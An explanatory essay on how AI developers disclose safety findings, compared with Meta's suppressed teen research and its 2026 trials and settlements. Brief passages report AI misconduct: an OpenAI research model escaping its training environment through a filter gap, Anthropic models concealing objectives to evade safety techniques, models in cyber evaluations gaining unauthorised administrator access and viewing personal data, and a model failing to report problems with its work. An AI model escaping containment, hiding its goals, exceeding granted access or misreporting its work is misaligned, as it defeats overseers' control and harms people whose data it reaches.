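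OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. Automated systems now inspect the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems for investigation. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company cannot use that extra computing power to build products to sell.

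OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, and only one was a safety test. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had a victim and was already public, so the company would have faced pressure to act regardless of its evaluation results. The announcement about Astra was more clearly voluntary. Astra had played no part in the attack, and because it was unreleased, nobody outside OpenAI could have tested it and found the same thing. OpenAI told the public, including its competitors, within a day of reaching its conclusion.

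Facebook's nearest equivalent was postponing Instagram for children, which it did only after the leak. But OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first warning, so the warning can't have delayed sales for long. The warning also helped advertise the model. It did cost OpenAI something, but probably much less than a finding that kept a model off the market altogether would have.

There was at least one more pause, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links to an internal research model that escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September by exploiting a gap in the network's filters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in August that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". How long a company can continue to act alone depends on whether its rivals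 slow down too.

### What developers don't publish

These cases concern findings that a company announced. For unannounced findings, the public relies mostly on accounts from current and former employees. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects some of these accounts. Its author, then on a training programme for AI safety researchers, was confident that the leading developers keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and called parts of the essay speculative.

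The essay introduces the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial reasons. A company might want to be known as the only safe developer, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It might have found a safeguard that works but costs too much, and want to avoid criticism for not using it. Or it might have found a problem it can't solve.

The first two motives are unlike Facebook's because they involve hiding a solution. A developer that keeps a good safeguard secret leaves its rivals' customers less safe, but it isn't misleading anyone about its own product. The essay compares this with self-driving cars. It cites an April 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who saw their companies' safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. The other two motives are much closer to Facebook's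 because the public would not learn of a reason to worry.

Accounts from current and former OpenAI staff conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said in reply to a related question that it had published most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he thought he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on a few projects when publishing research that drew attention to such risks. An unnamed former policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish work about a problem without also publishing a solution.

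All of these people could be right, since they worked on different subjects. French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems like hate speech and self-harm, while Gao was talking about existential risk. The comments from Anthropic provide even less evidence. Two researchers, asked about two years apart, said the company was generally willing to publish but weighed the benefit against the effort, and one also mentioned commercial costs. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page states that the company shares "some of these research findings" on emerging risks. That wording is equally consistent with the company hiding alarming findings and with its staff being too busy to write everything up. The essay's author thought that lack of time and similarly mundane reasons probably explained most unpublished safety research.

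The best-documented restrictions are at Google DeepMind. According to the essay's summary, an April 2025 Financial Times report by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris described a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and a rule that researchers must convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

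The embargo and the caution about Gemini's safety are separate matters. An embargo delays good and bad news alike, and a company can defend it as protecting trade secrets, although six months is a long time when developers replace their models so often. Holding back a paper because it makes Gemini look unsafe would resemble what Facebook's critics accused it of doing. But the report's claims about Gemini rely on former employees' impressions, and no specific suppressed finding has come to light.

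The same is true of the allegation that OpenAI suppressed internal research on AI's harm to the economy while publishing more flattering work. Such suppression would at least make commercial sense, because a forecast that AI will replace many workers might interest employers that want to cut costs, but it would alarm voters and the politicians who decide how to regulate OpenAI.

### Anthropic's prospectus

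Facebook was already a listed company when Haugen copied its research. OpenAI and Anthropic have been private for most of their history, so they had no stock-market shareholders to reassure. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, with a risk section of 69,800 words. Mills reports that the same section in Meta's prospectus had 15,600.

Several of the risks concern safety research itself. Anthropic's models now do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that misaligned models "could undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into the training of future models. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment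 "may decline as a result". According to Mills, it added that models might work too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

These admissions are damaging to a company because they cast doubt on its future system cards. If Anthropic gets worse at measuring alignment, a reassuring score next year will deserve less trust than the same score today.

Securities law encourages this sort of candour, since investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them. But a company can satisfy its lawyers with a long list of possible problems without mentioning those that have already occurred. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC charge that it had presented the misuse of users' data as merely possible when it knew that misuse had happened. Anthropic was more open on at least one subject, disclosing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems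 during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case the model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed the system's settings and looked at an individual's personal information.

Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, The State of AI predicted that the company would describe the risk of human extinction in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. This was only half right, because the prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though in a sentence that begins by saying "concerns have been raised" by various people, some of them inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

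That difference in tone bothered Mowshowitz (2026), who concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. A developer wants to seem worried when it talks to lawmakers, but it wants investors to think those worries are unlikely to slow its growth. At Facebook, the contrast was between what executives said in public and what the company's researchers wrote in private. Anthropic's contrast is less serious because both versions are public and anyone can compare them.

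Lansing suggests that the prospectus also explains why Anthropic's leaders agreed so readily with Jacob Coxon's warnings when he resigned in September. On this view, they could hardly deny the danger in public when a draft on file described it. The prospectus may have played a part, but Anthropic had been warning about catastrophic risk for years before it offered shares to the public.

A prospectus is written for people who might lose money by investing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers the risks to everyone else much less thoroughly, and calls for a second document to cover them. A survey showing that Claude made some teenagers lonelier would matter to investors only if it was likely to lead to lost customers, fines or damages.

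### Pressure from shareholders

Going public could also put more financial pressure on AI developers to be less cautious. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic holds back, and analysts decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe. The article also reports that Anthropic has been spending almost all of its revenue on research and development and expects that share to fall to 65%. If shareholders want it to fall faster, safety research that doesn't lead to a product would be an obvious place to cut.

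Private companies face this pressure too. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fundraising and competition already influenced Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety commitments did. A private investor who has put in a billion dollars can be as impatient as any shareholder. But a listed company's share price shows the public every day how investors value it, and employees who own shares will see how much bad news costs them.

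As Mowshowitz reads it, a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, so outside shareholders can't simply replace them for being too careful. This allows the founders to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it. Facebook kept its research on teenagers to itself even though Mark Zuckerberg has controlled a majority of shareholder votes for as long as the company has been public.

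Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If so, a finding that its models can't be trusted to do AI research would hurt Anthropic most, just as evidence of harm from heavy use hurt Facebook.

In November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also criticise the company for dropping a commitment to pause on its own if necessary. This charge differs from the one against Facebook because it concerns what Anthropic does about a danger it has described in public.

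Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in the document that sets out its principles for Claude. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. The argument may be right, but it applies only while Anthropic stays at the frontier. A test result that gave the company a strong reason to stop would threaten its income and its justification for existing, and its leaders would need to be unusually honest with themselves to accept it.

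## Do lawsuits punish AI developers for studying risk, as they punished Meta?

Internal research can also cost a company money in court. In 2026, American juries saw years of Meta's internal studies, slides and messages. Meta lost two trials in March, and in August it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with most states. An AI developer could reasonably wonder whether not studying its users would be safer.

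### Two verdicts in March

On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that the jurors considered statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri, and Antigone Davis, who had told senators in 2021 that the Instagram surveys didn't show causation. They also went through a checklist of things Meta allegedly knew but didn't disclose, such as how common posts about teenage suicide were. They counted thousands of violations, for a total penalty of $375 million.

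Meta's offence was misleading people, and its research mattered because it showed what the company knew when its executives made the statements. The state also had evidence from investigators who had posed as children on Meta's platforms and documented sexual solicitations, and testimony from former employees, psychiatric experts and teachers. Meta's lawyers replied that the company discloses risks and that some bad material gets past its safeguards. The jury rejected that defence, which should worry any company that reassures people about a risk and hopes that having disclosed it elsewhere will protect it.

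In August the judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for creating a public nuisance. He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on the platforms and ordered restrictions on AI chatbots, according to *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026).

The day after the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, blamed the two companies for a childhood addiction to their apps, which she said had damaged her mental health. The jurors decided by ten votes to two that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

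Kaley won $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct. Internal research probably affects punitive damages most, because a company looks much worse if it knew about a danger and carried on. Meta takes in $6 million roughly every 16 minutes, but the verdict mattered because it was a test for thousands of similar claims.

Meta didn't lose every test case. The Next Web's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* reports that a 15-year-old from Florida withdrew his claims against Meta days before trial and received no payment from the company. He had just settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap.

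### The August settlement

Tennessee took Meta to trial in Nashville in July. Its attorney general told the jury that employees had seen the harm through Meta's "systematic research program" but the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. The same jury heard a Meta data analyst argue for keeping research internal. A national settlement ended the trial when it was nearly over, so the jury never gave a verdict. The state's share is more than $750 million, according to *Tennessee to receive $750M of $17B Facebook, Instagram settlement* (Friedman, 2026).

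The same settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, after little more than a week. According to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), that case grew out of an investigation that followed The Wall Street Journal's 2021 stories. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research, obtained through discovery. Haugen's leak therefore led, five years later, to the release of many more documents than she had copied or could have known about.

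*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes a deal between Meta and 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta guaranteed $12 billion. It will owe roughly $5 billion more only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Other reports give totals between $16.68 billion and $18 billion. The lower figure, from Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026), seems to leave out $459.3 million for separate privacy claims. The higher figure includes an agreement with Texas, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Any of these totals is about a month of Meta's revenue, and the company has ten years to pay. Its shares rose 2.3%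 in early trading that day.

The settlement also creates an independent auditor, who can see raw data, internal documents and communications and reports to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen, of the non-profit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) mentions public summaries of the findings, so parents will probably see conclusions without the data behind them. The auditor checks that Meta makes the changes it promised, so the company could still keep a new survey of unhappy teenagers internal.

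New Mexico, which had already won its own case, stayed out of the main deal and soon won a separate lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data. In September, jurors decided that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, explain that the jury counted more than 43 million violations by multiplying the statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them. The judge said state law would justify more than $219 billion but awarded $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

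Legal experts expect an appeal court to cut that sum, because the state didn't have to prove that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it. But if the court upholds even part of the method used to calculate it, the cost of a misleading statement will depend on the size of its audience. For an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users, a careless claim on a product page could cost far more than an embarrassing study.

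| Case | Main claim | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Misleading consumers; public nuisance | $375 million, then $567 million | Meta said it would appeal the verdict |
| Kaley, Los Angeles | Negligence | $6 million, shared with YouTube | Judge refused a new trial; both companies appealed |
| Tennessee | Concealing harm to teenagers | No verdict | Settled in August |
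| Oakland, federal court | Deception and collecting children's data | No verdict | Settled in August, subject to court approval |
| New Mexico, privacy | Misleading consumers | $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |

### Is it safer not to know?

CNBC's Jonathan Vanian reported four days after the Los Angeles verdict that Meta's social science research had become a liability (excerpted in Currier, 2026, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*). Meta had hired social scientists more than a decade earlier, partly to show that it took the effects of its products seriously. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, said their findings seemed to contradict the way the company portrayed itself in public. This liability gives companies a legal reason to cut back such research, in addition to the "Haugen effect" that The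 National CIO Review describes.

The argument that lawsuits discourage companies from studying risk is good, especially for a company that doubts it would act on what it found. A company that fixes a harm it has studied gets a better product, which makes the study worthwhile. If it does nothing, plaintiffs can use the study as evidence against it. A manager who expects that outcome has good reason to cancel the study.

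Ignorance of a danger is a poor legal defence, though, because a plaintiff in a negligence case can usually win by proving that the company should have known about it. People outside the company can also produce the evidence, as New Mexico's investigators did by posing as children. Snap's head of user research testified that her team had never studied users' mental health, but plaintiffs still sued Snap, and it settled with Kaley before trial. The terms are secret, so the public can't tell whether Snap paid less because it had fewer damaging files.

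Some companies may respond to the verdicts by doing more research. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) quotes a prediction that companies will reassess the safety of their platforms and make sure they understand them. Companies have an incentive to do this, even if it is an easy prediction to make in the week of a verdict. They can't fix a dangerous feature they haven't identified, and the next jury may be less forgiving.

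### What Meta's lawyers did after 2021

The best evidence about the chilling effect comes from Meta and dates from after Haugen's leak but before any of these verdicts. On 7 July 2023, members of Instagram's well-being team were preparing slides for Mosseri when a company lawyer began editing them, soon joined by at least five others. Jurors in Oakland saw the team's messages to one another, which MLex (2026) describes.

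The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times. They also changed a line about teenagers and parents being "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply". One team member passed on an in-house lawyer's instruction to remove any "litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri and the head of product. Another said the aim was "to avoid more facebook files", meaning the Journal's 2021 series.

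Meta gave a more innocent account. Mosseri testified that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information, and that legal review was supposed to give executives the best information possible. Francesco Fogu, the design director who took part in the chat, said the team made sure that anything that disappeared from the start of the slides appeared later. The meeting went well enough that Instagram launched Teen Accounts, which added protections for younger users, the following year.

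Fogu may be right that the message got through. Even so, lawyers who keep numbers from the boss to protect him in court make it harder for him to run the product safely. The lawyers also failed to protect him. The judge overruled an earlier decision that parts of the chat were confidential, because the lawyers had given business advice rather than legal advice. Meta then had to explain the figures and, with more difficulty, the effort to remove them.

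In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that lawyers had also interfered with research on children using the company's virtual reality headsets. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He testified that Meta then ordered the researchers to delete the evidence. Meta called such accounts a false narrative built from selected examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

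The figure of 180 studies is fair evidence against the claim that Meta stopped doing research, but not against the complaint that lawyers decided what researchers could ask or write down.

In October 2025 a District of Columbia judge considered whether the District could use as evidence the advice Meta's lawyers had given to researchers studying teenagers. The District alleged that the lawyers had suggested blocking or limiting findings to reduce the company's liability. Legal advice is normally confidential, but the judge applied an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. She did not find Meta guilty of fraud. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

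These accounts suggest that Meta went on studying its users but became much more careful about what it wrote down and who saw it. Staff still knew from surveys that only 33% of teenagers had heard of Instagram's break reminder. Lawsuits also did not create the problem on their own. Meta stopped Project Mercury, its deactivation study, before Haugen had copied anything, and the 2023 chat mentions the leak as well as the danger of litigation. Under any legal system, a company that dislikes bad publicity will have reasons to suppress research.

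### A system card in front of a jury

Unlike Meta, AI developers publish many of their worrying results before anyone sues. Whether that protects them depends on what the plaintiff has to prove.

In a deception case, the plaintiff has to show that the company told customers something false or misleading, or left out something important. A system card is a good defence because it is hard to argue that a company concealed a result it published on its website. But lawyers can also compare the card with the company's advertising. If OpenAI promised businesses that its models always report problems with their work, a plaintiff could quote OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes failed to do so. The card itself can be deceptive if it describes a risk as "low" and internal messages show that staff disagreed.

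Failure to warn means not telling users about a danger that the company knew of, or should have known of, and that users wouldn't have noticed themselves. A card helps less with this because a lonely 15-year-old won't read a long technical document before opening ChatGPT. A short message in the app would be a much better warning. But a bank's software team might be expected to read the card before giving a model access to its systems.

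Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. Courts ask, among other things, whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and a test result in a model card is strong evidence that it could. But the same card may also contain evidence of care, such as how the developer tested the model, what it fixed and which safeguards it added.

Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* applies this reasoning to a lawsuit in Illinois, where the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. ChatGPT had told a woman that her lawyer's advice was wrong. The article predicts that OpenAI will cite its system card as a kind of warning, and that Nippon Life will answer that what matters is what the company built. It also notes that OpenAI had published research on why language models state false things confidently, so the company could hardly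 call such an error unforeseeable.

That is persuasive for errors in general but weaker for a particular injury, because a developer can know that a model sometimes invents facts without knowing that it will turn a particular client against her lawyer. The article also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks developers have almost no insight into why a model gives a particular answer. It concludes that they therefore can't call its failures unpredictable. His claim could just as easily help the defence, because a developer that can't explain an answer may well have been unable to predict it, though selling something so poorly understood may still be negligent.

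| Claim | How a card could help the developer | How it could help the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The company disclosed the risk | Its advertising contradicted the card |
| Failure to warn | Expert customers could read it | Ordinary users never saw it |
| Negligence | It describes tests and safeguards | It proves that the company foresaw the harm |

Lawyers could use OpenAI's published figures on mental health both against the company and in its defense. On difficult test conversations about psychosis and mania, 8% of the updated model's replies broke the company's guidelines, down from 73%. If a user in a psychotic episode then came to harm, the family's lawyer would cite the 8% to prove that OpenAI knew its model could still fail, and OpenAI's lawyer would cite the drop from 73% to prove that the company had been working on the problem.

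If OpenAI had kept both numbers private and the case had reached discovery, the family's lawyer could have demanded them and also accused the company of concealment. Publishing them would therefore have done OpenAI little harm in that lawsuit, though it might have encouraged other people to sue. If OpenAI had never run the test, the family would have had no 8% figure to quote, but OpenAI would have had no evidence of improvement. The family could then have asked why a company with hundreds of millions of users hadn't checked.

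Keeping a bad result secret is therefore usually the worst choice for a company that expects to be sued. It is less clear whether publishing the result is better than never studying the risk.

### The chatbot lawsuits

By late March 2026, OpenAI was fighting more than a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harm. Google and Character.AI, a platform for chatbot companions, faced others. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes claims that chatbots helped people plan suicide or drew them into delusions. Plaintiffs blame design choices, such as making a chatbot seem human, much as Kaley's lawyers blamed endless scrolling.

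Social media companies have long relied on Section 230, an American law that protects them from liability for what users post. Kaley's lawyers focused on design partly to get around it. AI developers will find the law harder to use, since a chatbot's replies come from their own product. In one case, Character.AI argued instead that its chatbots' replies were protected speech. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and the company later settled.

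In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California blame ChatGPT for his suicide. Their son's phone contained his conversations, so they began with the kind of evidence that Meta's critics waited years for. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company's systems could detect that he was in danger, which raises the question of why nothing stopped the conversations. The parents also allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing of GPT-4o to release the model ahead of Google.

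In an amended complaint that October, the family relied on rules for model behavior that OpenAI had published voluntarily. They argue that successive versions weakened the instruction to refuse conversations about suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused the boy's death. It says he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

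These are allegations and denials, so they are little help in judging who should win. But they show that openness can help a plaintiff, who couldn't have compared two versions of the rules if OpenAI had kept them private. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that its testers had been uneasy and that it had no launch test for flattery. A cautious lawyer would have advised against these admissions, which could be even more useful to someone suing over a delusion.

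But OpenAI doesn't seem to have stopped publishing. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, it released estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. It also reported an improvement, so the release was partly a defence. Anthropic's admission in June 2026 that its new models had got worse in some respects on suicide and self-harm is better evidence, because it came three months after the Meta verdicts and did the company no obvious good. Both cases count against the claim that lawsuits have already frightened developers into silence about their tests. They don't show whether developers have decided against starting research on users, because such a decision would leave no findings to publish.

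Smaller companies may go out of business before a court examines their research. *Tennessee Attorney General Fights to Protect Children and Consumers in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that Character.AI's developer has filed for bankruptcy and that a group of state attorneys general joined the proceedings in October 2026 to protect their claims. Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against the company, including the discovery that might have revealed what the company knew.

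### Making research less dangerous to do

A legal duty to test would directly address the temptation to avoid studying risk. Drug companies can't avoid bad results by skipping clinical trials, because they can't sell a drug without them. If every large chatbot company had to measure emotional dependence among its users each year, no company would look worse than a rival just because the rival hadn't checked. The rules would have to specify the questions and the method, or companies would choose surveys too small or too vague to find anything. The state AI laws in force or on the way focus on catastrophes and wouldn't require companies to measure emotional dependence.

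The penalty for ignoring such a duty would also have to be large. One internal document shown to the Oakland jury describes how Meta responds to regulators: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine."

Lawmakers could instead protect companies that publish research on risk. American law already limits the use of some safety evidence in lawsuits. If a company repairs a dangerous product after an accident, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise delay repairs. Federal law also keeps certain hospital safety reports out of lawsuits so that staff will report mistakes.

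Full protection of this kind would be too generous to AI developers. Much of the case against Meta depended on its own research, and injured people shouldn't lose their best evidence because the company published it. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using a promptly published study to win punitive damages, but still let them use it to prove that the harm was foreseeable and to claim compensation. The rule shouldn't cover internal messages about ignoring the study, or anything the company kept secret, so it wouldn't have protected Meta's 2023 slides. Companies would then have a reason to publish early.

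Neither remedy would help much if the company still controlled every study of its users. The National CIO Review reports that outside researchers want independent review to continue even when companies do their own research. If a university could survey ChatGPT users and, with their consent, match their answers to OpenAI's records, it would have no reason to fear that the findings would be used against it in court, and OpenAI's lawyers wouldn't edit them.
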